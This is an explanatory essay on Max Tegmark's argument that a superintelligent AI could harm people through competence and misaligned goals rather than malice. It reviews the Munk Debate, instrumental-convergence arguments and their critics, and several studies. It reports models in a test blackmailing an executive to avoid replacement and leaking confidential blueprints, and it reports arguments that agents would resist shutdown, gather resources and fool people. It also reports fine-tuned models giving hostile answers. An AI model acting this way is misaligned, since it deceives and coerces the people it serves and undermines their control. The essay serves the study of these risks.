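# Competence, not malice: Max Tegmark's anthill and black rhino arguments about AI risk

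## What the ant and rhino examples claim

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. Since 2015 he has argued that a very capable AI could do people enormous harm, including driving them extinct, without any ill will toward them. He points out that people who dam a valley flood the anthills in it, and that people wiped out the West African black rhino, without hating either animal.

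When someone calls AI dangerous, people often ask why a machine would want to hurt us. Rudyard Griffiths, who moderated a public debate on AI in Toronto in June 2023, put this question to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in an interview published by The Hub (2023), saying that AI systems don't have intentions the way we do. Tegmark uses the ant and rhino examples to argue that a machine can hurt people without wanting to, as a side effect of something else it is doing.

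In this argument, a superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, whether or not the system feels or wants anything, so a heat-seeking missile has one. Goals are misaligned when pursuing them conflicts with what people want or need. Competence is skill at achieving goals, whatever they are.

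Malice means treating harm to others as a goal in itself. Indifference means giving their interests no weight, for or against, so it is not a weak form of malice. For example, a driver whose windscreen kills insects is not even mildly trying to kill them.

### Where the wording comes from

The ant example reached a large audience in October 2015, when the physicist Stephen Hawking answered questions on Reddit. A teacher of AI courses had written in about "The Terminator Conversation", the teacher's name for a regular argument with students over whether AI might turn evil. The teacher thought it would not, because software has no motives and ruthlessly optimises a function that people wrote. In the teacher's view, the real danger lies in odd cases that nobody foresaw.

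Hawking largely agreed, and warned that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." Tegmark (2015) reprinted the answer in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* on the Future of Life Institute's website on 12 October. Hawking argued that a superintelligent AI will be very good at achieving its aims, and that we are in trouble if those aims don't match ours. "You're probably not an evil ant-hater who steps on ants out of malice", he told the teacher, but if you run a hydroelectric project and there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, the ants are out of luck.

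Tegmark used the same scene that month in an interview with the columnist David Pogue. The interview, *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, accompanied Pogue's column in the October 2015 issue of Scientific American. Tegmark asked whether Pogue would stomp on an ant for kicks, and Pogue said no. Tegmark then asked him to suppose that he ran a big hydroelectric plant and discovered an anthill in the flood zone just before turning on the water. Tegmark said Pogue would go ahead, but not out of hatred. "It's just that your goals weren't aligned with the goals of the ants", Tegmark explained, and Pogue had more power than they did. This is the most useful of the early versions because it lists the conflict of goals and the imbalance of power separately.

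Hawking's sentences and Tegmark's are nearly identical. Hawking sat on the institute's scientific advisory board, so the two could easily have shared the wording, but neither text shows who wrote it first.

The example also appears in the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a page that corrects common misunderstandings. The page's reading list includes talks from a 2017 conference, so the current list dates from 2017 or later, though the passage about ants may be older. The page states the contrast as "The real worry isn't malevolence, but competence" and illustrates it with ants: "Humans don't generally hate ants, but we're more intelligent than they are". If we want a dam where the anthill is, we build it at the ants' expense. The page refers to intelligence where the interview with Pogue referred to power, and that substitution needs its own argument.

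Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) gives the ant example in its first chapter, shortly after a table of definitions. Extracts from the book on sive.rs include Hawking's ant sentence almost word for word, but omit the word "evil". The next line is the myths page's closing line about keeping humanity out of the ants' position.

The rhino example comes from *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), an essay published in TIME magazine on 25 April 2023. Tegmark compared the public response to AI with the film *Don't Look Up*, in which people ignore an object on course to destroy the Earth. If superintelligence wipes us out, Tegmark wrote, "it probably won't be because it turned evil or conscious", but because it became competent and had goals misaligned with ours. Tegmark argued that people exterminated the rhino "not because we were rhino-haters", but because we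 were cleverer and had other plans for its habitats and horns. Tegmark suggested that an AI might kill us by removing the oxygen from the air to stop metal corroding, but thought it much likelier that we would die from a mundane side effect that we could not foresee, as the rhinos could not.

The rhino example is stronger than the ant example in one way, because it describes the real extinction of a large animal that many people would have liked to keep. The dam is a thought experiment about insects that few people mind losing. But the rhinos also had horns that people wanted, which makes their case slightly different from that of ants that were merely in the way.

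Other writers still use the ant example. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Cal Newport quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on builders who put up a skyscraper where ants used to live: "we're not trying to kill the ants". Yudkowsky was discussing the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues at length that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction.

### The Munk Debate

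On 22 June 2023, two months after the TIME essay, Tegmark argued the case before a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall at the Munk Debates, a Toronto series in which the audience votes before and after. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Tegmark and Bengio spoke for it, as Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* records. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute spoke against.

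In the interviews before the debate, LeCun told Griffiths that AI safety was an engineering problem, like making a turbojet safe, and that if people couldn't build a safe superintelligence, they wouldn't build one. Mitchell thought that current AI systems had no desires or agency of their own, and that talk of extinction could deprive humanity of some of AI's benefits.

Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe us out: malicious use, economic competition, and an AI that relentlessly pursues a goal at odds with ours. He said the third was usually how people had driven other species extinct. We cut down the rainforest for money, and the animals that lived there vanished "more as a by-product". According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the debate recording, Tegmark's opening statement also likened the danger to people wiping out other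 species through conflicting goals. The summary doesn't mention a rhino, so it is safest to attribute the rhino to the TIME essay and the general comparison with lost species to the debate.

Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, gives the opening tally as 67% for the motion and 33% against, with 92% of the audience willing to change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so Griffiths tried a show of hands, and the organisers then emailed ballots to the ticket-holders. The video displayed a result of 61–39, but a comment under von Wendt's post gives the final count from the debate's own page as 64–36, still for the motion.

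The winner of a Munk debate is the side that gains votes, so LeCun and Mitchell won. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) puts the swing at three points, while Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* puts it at four, possibly because of rounding. In a 2023 notice, Munk Debates said that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, which isn't quite right, because three points is the net change and many more people could have switched in both directions. Nobody outside the organisers knows how many ticket-holders returned the emailed ballot either, so the swing is poor evidence about which side argued better. It is safer to say that about two-thirds of those voting supported the motion both before and after the debate.

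### The argument, step by step

Taken out of the valley and the savannah, Tegmark's argument looks like this:

1. A superintelligence is very good at attaining its goals, whatever they are.
2. To do another party serious harm, it is enough to have goals that conflict with theirs and the greater power. Hatred is unnecessary.
3. A superintelligence may have goals that conflict with ours.
4. So a superintelligence may do us serious harm without malice.

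The opening premise is true by definition, but there is a small gap between it and the next, because the first concerns skill and the second concerns power. A brilliant planner in a locked room has plenty of skill but little power. The Future of Life Institute fills the gap by arguing that intelligence brings control, since people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger. It argues that an AI with an internet connection wouldn't need a robot body, because it could outwit financial markets and manipulate or pay people to act for it. That is plausible, but it is an extra claim, and the ant example can't support it because the dam-builder already has bulldozers.

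The ant and rhino examples strongly support premise 2. The claim that harm requires hatred is universal, so one counterexample refutes it, and construction routinely kills ants that nobody hates. So "AI won't hate us, therefore we're safe" is a bad argument, even if AI turns out to be safe for some other reason.

The examples can't show that a conflict is likely, because both start with the conflict already in place. Tegmark puts the anthill in the flood zone because the story would be pointless otherwise, but most anthills aren't in flood zones. To learn how often a superintelligence's goals would clash with ours, we need to know something about how AI systems come to have goals, which neither example covers.

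Tegmark gives his reasons for expecting a clash separately from the ant and rhino examples. In the interview with Pogue, he retold the myth of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got his wish, which turned even his food and daughter to gold. A smart machine that obeys us to the letter could go wrong in the same way. In the TIME essay, Tegmark added that almost any open-ended goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Bengio gave much the same answer when Griffiths asked why an AI would want to harm us. For a probability, the essay cites a survey in which, by Tegmark's account, half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Researchers' guesses may be good or bad evidence, but they are evidence about how likely extinction is, which the rhino example can't provide.

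How much this matters depends on what the argument is meant to justify. The myths page compares AI safety research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house probably won't burn down. For a modest research budget, "may" is nearly enough. To justify stopping or slowing a whole industry, you would want some idea of the odds, and the debaters disagreed widely about those. In von Wendt's summary, Tegmark put the risk above 10%, while LeCun thought it was about as small as the risk of an asteroid wiping us out.

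### The anthill in numbers

A small calculation shows what separates malice, indifference and care. The figures are invented, purely as an illustration. Suppose a planner spares the anthill only if

weight given to the ants × the ants' loss > cost of sparing them.

Suppose the ants would lose 100 units from flooding, and the planner would lose 20 by moving the dam. A cleverer planner might find a design that keeps the anthill dry while losing only 5.

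| Planner's attitude | Weight | Weight × loss | Spares them at a cost of 20? | Spares them at a cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | −0.5 | −50 | No | No |
| Indifference | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Slight care | 0.1 | 10 | No | Yes |
| Substantial care | 0.5 | 50 | Yes | Yes |

At a cost of 20, three of the four planners flood the anthill, and Tegmark's point is that the ants could not tell those three apart. The table also shows that a planner can care about the ants and still drown them, which the examples leave out. With these numbers, caring changes the decision only when the weight on the ants exceeds 0.2.

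Malice and indifference lead to different actions when the ants are not in the way. Suppose the anthill is on a hillside, where the water would reach it only if the planner dug an extra channel for 10. Sparing the ants now saves money, so its cost is −10. The indifferent planner, who values the ants at 0, leaves them alone because 0 is more than −10. The malicious planner, who values them at −50, pays for the channel. Similarly, an indifferent superintelligence would be dangerous only to people who were in the way of its goals, so the danger depends largely on how often that would happen.

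Greater competence also saves the ants if the planner cares slightly about them, because the better design lowers the cost of sparing them from 20 to 5, and a weight of 0.1 is then enough. It makes no difference to the indifferent planner, who gives the ants no weight and so won't accept any cost to spare them. But greater competence can also harm the ants. A better engineer might get so much more electricity from the valley that giving up part of it would cost 60, and then even the planner with substantial care would flood it. The arithmetic doesn't show which effect would dominate.

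In *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, written the day after the debate, the economist Joshua Gans in effect disputes that sparing people would hinder a superintelligent machine. He argues that killing us wouldn't be easy and that starting a war would make us more of a threat. He also argues that there are far more resources off the Earth than on it, and that a patient machine that didn't yet know what it might need from the Earth would want to keep its options open. If Gans is right, sparing people would hinder the machine little or even help it, so it would leave us alive even if it gave us no weight.

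Part of this objection misses Tegmark's point. Asking why a machine would bother to kill people assumes that it would need a motive, but the dam-builder kills the ants without having any aim that involves them. Riches elsewhere don't protect the valley either, if the planner can have both. The point about keeping options open is better, because it gives even an indifferent machine a reason for restraint. But it is only a reason to avoid wrecking the planet, and a machine could do that without leaving people in charge. Gans concedes that the machine might use some other means of control, and adds that we probably wouldn't notice.

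## Whether machines have goals or a drive to compete with us

Gans and Tegmark both assume that a superintelligent machine would have goals, but they disagree about what it would do to pursue them. Of Tegmark's opponents in the Toronto debate, Mitchell thought that AI systems don't want anything, and LeCun thought that they would have no wish for power over us.

### Tools that want nothing

Before the debate, Mitchell told The Hub that the AI systems of the day were machines and tools, and that "They don't want anything." She thought people see goals in these systems because we tend to project them onto anything that uses language. Her example was a press report that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a test that websites use to keep out bots) and had lied to the worker. Mitchell looked into it and found that a person had guided the model with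 prompts throughout and so, on her account, had done most of the scheming. That person had suggested the odd-job site TaskRabbit and typed everything in, and GPT-4 couldn't access the web.

The Future of Life Institute answers the objection that machines can't have goals with the example of a heat-seeking missile. It argues that goals in the behavioural sense are the ones that should trouble us, since someone being chased by the missile wouldn't find that objection reassuring.

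The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of attributing goals to machines. He argued that we can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as an agent that has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them, which he called the intentional stance. Physics is enough to predict how a rock will fall, but hardly anyone could predict a chess program's next move from its circuits. A decent player can often guess the move by assuming that the program is trying to win. The intentional stance is justified by how well it predicts, and it doesn't require the program to feel anything.

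The missile passes this test because it turns when the plane turns, which an unguided bomb wouldn't do. So if Mitchell means that AI systems have no felt desires, she may well be right, but that doesn't make us any safer.

Tegmark's missile example shows that a machine can have a goal without having a mind, but not that machines will have the long-range goals and free choice of means his argument requires. The missile has one target and a few minutes to reach it, and it can only steer. It doesn't resist the technician who disarms it, and it destroys itself in achieving its goal. A dam-builder plans years ahead and chooses among many methods, some of which involve other people.

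In a March 2008 talk, whose transcript was published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that a sufficiently powerful chess robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, unless its makers designed it very carefully. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goals only have meaning within the chess positions it searches. More computing power lets it examine more positions, but none of them includes the option of breaking into another computer. This objection seems right about chess programs, but it is much less reassuring about a system that can send emails and run code.

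Such systems are now common. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes how a "language agent" works. A user states an objective in ordinary words, a language model writes a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and updates it as results come in.

The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of the tasks such agents can complete by the time a skilled person would need for them. In March 2025, the best public models completed about half of the tasks that would take a person an hour. METR has found that the length of task models can complete about half the time is growing quickly, and it is now many hours.

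Mitchell's remark that AI had no agency fairly described GPT-4 with a person typing in its suggestions, but it doesn't fit a system that can do many hours' worth of software work with little help. Still, people choose METR's tasks, and the tasks end. The results show that agents can pursue an assigned goal for a long time, not that they form goals of their own. Someone who shares Mitchell's view can still call these agents very capable tools.

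An agent with a finite task may not stop when the task is done, however. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check and recheck the count. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and no other action does better, it will keep checking. The example depends on an agent that pursues any increase in its probability of success, however small. Software that reports "done" and exits doesn't do this, so whether an agent stops depends largely on which kind people build.

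### Orangutans and tax returns

LeCun expected future machines to pursue goals, since people would give them some, but he didn't expect them to want to dominate us. He told Griffiths that people have relationships of dominance and submission because we evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, as baboons and chimpanzees did. Orangutans, he said, "don't have any desire to dominate anybody". He added that even among humans, the smartest generally aren't the ones who want to lead.

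LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had made the case at greater length in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They compare intelligence to horns or sharp claws, which help an animal get what it wants but don't determine what it wants. They argue that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, whereas AI systems didn't evolve that way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals we set. They add that female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males frequently fight for dominance. They concede that male orangutans sometimes fight over females too, which weakens the orangutan example but fits their suggestion that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence.

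Most of this objection is right, and the people it is aimed at largely agree with it. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have. He warns against reading human passions into machines, and thinks an artificial mind need not care about food, rivals or reputation, "not even to the slightest degree". The two sides disagree about whether an AI would need a survival instinct to act as if it had one.

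Bostrom, Omohundro and Bengio think it wouldn't, because of instrumental subgoals, which are things worth pursuing because they help with many other goals. Put together, their reasoning runs:

1. An agent has a goal that lies some way in the future.
2. The agent is usually more likely to achieve the goal if it is still operating then.
3. So it has a reason to stay in operation, even if it places no value on its own survival.
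4. Matter, energy, space and computing power help with almost any goal, so it has a reason to acquire them as well.
5. People can switch it off, and they use many of the same resources, so it has a reason to influence or control people.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces the first three steps to a chess example, in which a chess player should try to stay on because "being turned off means that you play no chess". Bengio continued to the last step in his answer to Griffiths. He said that an agent must survive to achieve anything, that surviving may require it to control its environment, and that this may mean pleasing or fooling the people in it.

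None of the five steps involves a wish to dominate. The dam-builder floods the ants to use the valley, not to rule them. Bostrom compares this to filing tax returns, which people do because failing to would interfere with most of their other plans, though nobody would say that humans have a "drive" to do it. LeCun and Zador give good reasons to think that an AI wouldn't have an appetite for power, but it could still seek power because lacking it would interfere with its other goals.

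Machines' lack of a desire to dominate still matters, because people who enjoy dominating others may keep grabbing power long after it stops being useful, whereas an agent that seeks power only as a means has no reason to take more than is useful for its goal. LeCun separately argues that engineers will build machines to be subservient, although the forum post *Munk AI debate* expresses doubt that his proposed design would achieve this.

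### Useful to have or worth pursuing

A more damaging criticism of the five steps comes from philosophers who accept that AI might be dangerous but don't think this argument shows it. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes the claim that power, resources and so on would be useful to an AI from the claim that it would probably be rational for the AI to pursue them. The second doesn't follow from the first, because pursuing something takes time and effort and may fail. Being a billionaire would help Gallow in many ways, but Gallow isn't trying to become one, because the wealth isn't worth the time it would take. Similarly, if an AI's only goal were to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for it to stop and hoard resources on the way, since that would delay the milk.

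This means that even if an AI has *a* reason to stay on or gather resources (steps 3 and 4 in the list above), we can't infer that it will probably do so. Tegmark's argument can still work if an AI merely may do so, but anyone who calls catastrophe the default outcome needs the stronger claim that it probably will.

Gallow then asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we knew nothing about its desires and treated them as drawn at random. In a one-off choice between any two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, so it has no general bias towards grabbing resources. Some biases do appear when the agent makes a sequence of choices. Suppose it is offered a different prize on each of five days, and taking one ends the game. It takes the first prize only if it prefers that prize to the other four. If we have no reason to expect it to favour any particular prize,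 there is a one in five chance that it takes the first and a four in five chance that it waits. Gallow finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later, as well as biases towards keeping one's current desires and leaving less to chance.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

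Even the bias towards more choices isn't a bias towards staying alive. Gallow imagines an agent choosing between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette. Roulette has a one-in-six chance of killing the agent, but if it survives, it gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play roulette, because more possible plans begin that way.

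Tarsney defends part of the original claim. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, that it can bring about. If one position allows everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the position with more options. But many pairs of positions can't be compared this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster prefers the first position, because it can avoid the disaster for certain rather than with a chance of five in six. An agent that only wants one particular prize prefers the second, because its chance of getting the prize is a half rather than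 a third. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on the agent's goals, which the original claim assumes we don't know.

Tarsney argues that most agents that maximise expected utility would be tempted by a good chance at nearly absolute power, unless they expect to do very well without it or pursuing it would require very large sacrifices. Nearly absolute power here means the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. In the anthill example, the dam-builder already has something close to absolute power over the ants. But if future AI systems have many rivals and any power grab carries large risks, the claim that power is useful for most goals may be of little help in predicting what they will do.

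In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) also argues that showing AI systems would seek some power isn't enough, because the catastrophic version of the argument depends on them seeking so much that humanity permanently loses control. He accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. In terms of the anthill arithmetic, he gives other people substantial weight, whereas a planner that gave them none would rob the bank if it expected to get away with it. So the argument depends on an AI that puts very little weight on us, and we can't tell from the usefulness of power whether we will get one.

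Thorstad also challenges the mathematical results that people cite as evidence for power-seeking. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in a simple model, most ways of shuffling rewards among the possible states favour actions that keep more options open. Shutdown is a state with no way out, so most of these shuffles favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. Dreamland now offers the most options, so the same theorem suggests that most agents would go there. If that is right, we have an easy way to make dangerous AI harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then the number of options is a poor guide to how agents behave.

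This seems a strong objection to arguments from randomly chosen goals, but it doesn't apply to Omohundro's chess player, which has a reason to stay on because it wants to play chess and can't do so in Dreamland.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Gallow concludes that we need careful empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to want. Thorstad offers a small piece of evidence. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and explained why. But this only shows how the model answers a question about ethics, not how it acts when carrying out a task.

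For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers on behalf of the AI company Anthropic. Each model acted as an email agent at a fictional company, with a harmless business goal such as promoting American competitiveness. The agent could read the company's messages and send its own without approval. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive who was having an affair was about to shut the agent down and replace it with a system that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, blackmail almost disappeared.

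The runs most relevant to Tegmark's argument are those in which a goal conflict was the only pressure. The agent was instructed to serve American interests, the company had turned to a more global strategy, and an outsider who shared the agent's goal asked for confidential blueprints. Every model leaked them at least some of the time. The set-up included no ill will and no threat to replace the agent, so this is close to the dam-builder's situation, with the employer in the place of the ants.

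The scenarios were contrived, as critics said. The researchers deliberately left the agents few other ways to achieve their goals, and they conceded that putting the important facts so close together may have nudged the models towards using them. They also knew of no such case in real use at the time. So the 96% figure can't be used to estimate how often an office assistant will blackmail anyone, and these models are now well over a year old. But even a contrived case in which models leak blueprints is enough to refute the claim that AI systems can't act against us because they have no desires.

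The models may also have recognised a test and played the part they thought was expected. The researchers checked this with Claude Opus 4 by sorting runs according to what it wrote in its reasoning. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. Play-acting should have produced the opposite pattern, although a model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that drives its behaviour. The experiment also has a weakness that more realism wouldn't fix, because the researchers gave the agents their goals and told them to pursue those goals firmly. It therefore shows what some models did once they had a goal that clashed with their employer's, but not how often ordinary training would give them one.

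## Whether competence is the right thing to fear

Mitchell doesn't think a truly intelligent machine could ruin us by misreading a request. At the Munk Debate, according to Video Highlight, she called it a fallacy to imagine a machine that is smarter than people in every respect but lacks the common sense to see that someone who asks for a fix for climate change doesn't want humanity to go extinct. In her view, intelligence includes insight into one's own goals and the likely effects of one's actions. She added that it would make no sense to give unchecked autonomy and resources to a machine without that insight. In a 2019 New York Times opinion piece, she had similarly argued that the parts of human intelligence can't easily be separated.

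Today's language models usually cope well with sloppy instructions, which is a good objection to the King Midas story, at least if you take the story literally.

### Knowing what we want and caring about it

But a machine can understand a wish without caring about it. Con artists have to understand what their victims want. A tenant's lawyer may know what the landlord meant by a badly drafted clause and still hold the landlord to the wording. A commenter under *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* thought that Tegmark and Bengio missed a chance to make this point during the debate.

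The reply is an instance of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis is hard to deny on that definition, because skill at achieving goals doesn't determine what the goals are. Mitchell uses the word in a richer sense, so part of the disagreement is verbal. By her definition, a machine that plans brilliantly and ignores our wishes may not count as superintelligent, but it is just as dangerous. Its insight into its own goals won't help us either if those goals don't include our wellbeing.

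In the TIME essay, Tegmark asks whether an orangutan in a rainforest that people are clearing would be reassured to hear that more intelligent life forms are "automatically more kind and compassionate". He is answering people who think intelligence brings kindness. Mitchell didn't argue that, but the example also works against her argument. The loggers can easily work out that the orangutan would rather keep its tree, and more common sense wouldn't give them a reason to stop.

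The orthogonality thesis only concerns which minds are possible, though, not which ones people will build. Another commenter under the same post thinks the thesis is almost certainly true but very weak evidence of danger. A single brilliant mind with an inhuman goal would confirm it, and it is compatible with LeCun's view that engineers can give AI systems good goals without much trouble.

Developers train models on human writing and then reward helpful behaviour, which should bring the models closer to human values than a mind picked at random would be. How close they get is an open question. Bengio told The Hub that evidence from economics and from more than a decade of AI research suggests it is very hard to ask a machine for what we intend, and that a small mismatch can grow.

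So Mitchell's argument depends on training that makes the machine aim at what we mean, not only know it. More common sense would then make the machine safer. But if training makes it aim at high marks from human graders, more common sense would make it better at impressing them, which could include fooling them.

### Accidents instead of plans

Tegmark's argument also assumes that a machine with the wrong goal will pursue it skilfully. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned this in a blog post. He wrote that people usually fear a "supercoherent" machine, one that narrowly pursues a single goal. Humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet we are a "hot mess" of inconsistent and self-undermining behaviour.

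His evidence was a small survey. Four people drew up lists of 60 AI models, animals, famous humans and institutions. Five others ranked everything on the lists by intelligence, and six more ranked it by coherence, meaning how well its behaviour fitted a single set of goals. The entities that the first group thought smarter tended to be the ones that the second group thought less coherent. The result is some evidence of how people use the words "intelligent" and "coherent", but it shows little about machines.

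Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the effect directly. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers, and the work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They generally gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error and variance is the inconsistent part. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy has bias, while one that shows you a different weight each time has variance. The researchers use "error-incoherence" for the share of the total error that comes from variance. At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time, as you would expect from a machine steadily pursuing the wrong goal, and at 1 its mistakes are all inconsistent.

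The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, 500 software repairs, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. On every kind of task, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less consistent their errors became. Even when a model attempted the same science question repeatedly, the attempts with longer-than-usual reasoning were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors varied more.

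The effect of model size was less clear. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were less consistent, but this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

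Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. If they are right, the danger would come largely from incompetence, which Hawking's line about malice and competence leaves out.

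### Problems with the measurement

Critics soon pointed out that variance can account for a large share of a model's errors even when those errors are tiny. RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, made this objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as extremely incoherent, though it hardly ever goes wrong. RobertM also thought that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments.

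Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more serious problem with the multiple-choice results. When a model's most common answer to a question is correct, the formula counts nearly all of its errors on that question as variance. A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum score of 1, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125. Across a set of questions, the score is roughly the number of times the model departs from its usual answer divided by the number of times it is wrong.

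Some invented figures show how this can make a better model look worse. Suppose two models each try ten questions ten times.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Five hard questions | Same wrong answer every time (50 errors) | Always right (0 errors) |
| Five easier questions | Right 8 times in 10 (10 errors) | Right 9 times in 10 (5 errors) |
| Departures from its usual answer | 10 | 5 |
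| Error-incoherence | 10 ÷ 60 = 0.17 | 5 ÷ 5 = 1 |

The stronger model changes its answer half as often, but its incoherence score is six times as high.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the multiple-choice data, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, the largest model in each of three families was more consistent than the smallest by all four measures, reversing the earlier trend with size. That leaves little reason to think that language models become less coherent as they grow.

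The link with longer reasoning holds up better. Models are less accurate on the questions they reason about longest, which should lower the score, not raise it. But *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation unrelated to the models. For many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one, so answers would vary more across longer attempts.

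In a reply to RobertM, Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the hasty blog post that accompanied the study but defended the paper. He argued that if a model's remaining errors are mostly variance, any unintended goal it pursues is less likely to stay the same over time or across copies of the model. This would reassure someone worried about a plot that takes months and needs many copies to cooperate.

The possibility that a superintelligence would be incoherent is less comforting if the worry is that we will share the rhinos' fate. People didn't need a consistent plan to wipe out the rhinos. Some wanted horns and others wanted land. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion accepts that the first superintelligence may be quite incoherent, but thinks it would still leave us in the ants' position.

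The study also provides little evidence about badly chosen goals, the Midas problem. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers, because bias can only be measured against a target. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve.

### Hostile answers from insecure code

Hawking and Tegmark both play down malice, but a strange experimental result makes that harder to do. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to answer requests for code with code that contained security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

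Control models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, didn't turn hostile. So the hostility seems to have come from what the examples implied about whoever was writing the answers, since adding a security hole to someone's program without telling them is what a saboteur would do.

Later experiments found the same effect with other training material. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models after narrow training in medicine, finance or sports, using 168 prompts from outside those subjects and eight answers to each. It reports misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) gives rates between about 17% and 35% across four models, while comparable training on well-behaved answers rarely produced any misaligned ones. Most answers were therefore still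 acceptable, even though researchers had deliberately trained the models on bad ones.

The effect also appears after training on answers written to game a stated metric rather than do the work. Developers could easily reward such answers by accident, so the effect may not require deliberate spoiling.

### Malice or a character

In the anthill calculation, the malicious planner was the one willing to give something up to drown the ants. A model gives up nothing by writing hostile text, so these experiments can't show that it is malicious in that sense.

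There is better evidence that the models are playing a character. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found that the internal features that became more active after the harmful training included ones for sarcasm, for manipulation, and for role-play in which the model steps out of its job as an assistant. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant persona inside a model before any harmful fine-tuning. On this account, narrow training brings out a villain that the model could already play, presumably because human writing is full of villains.

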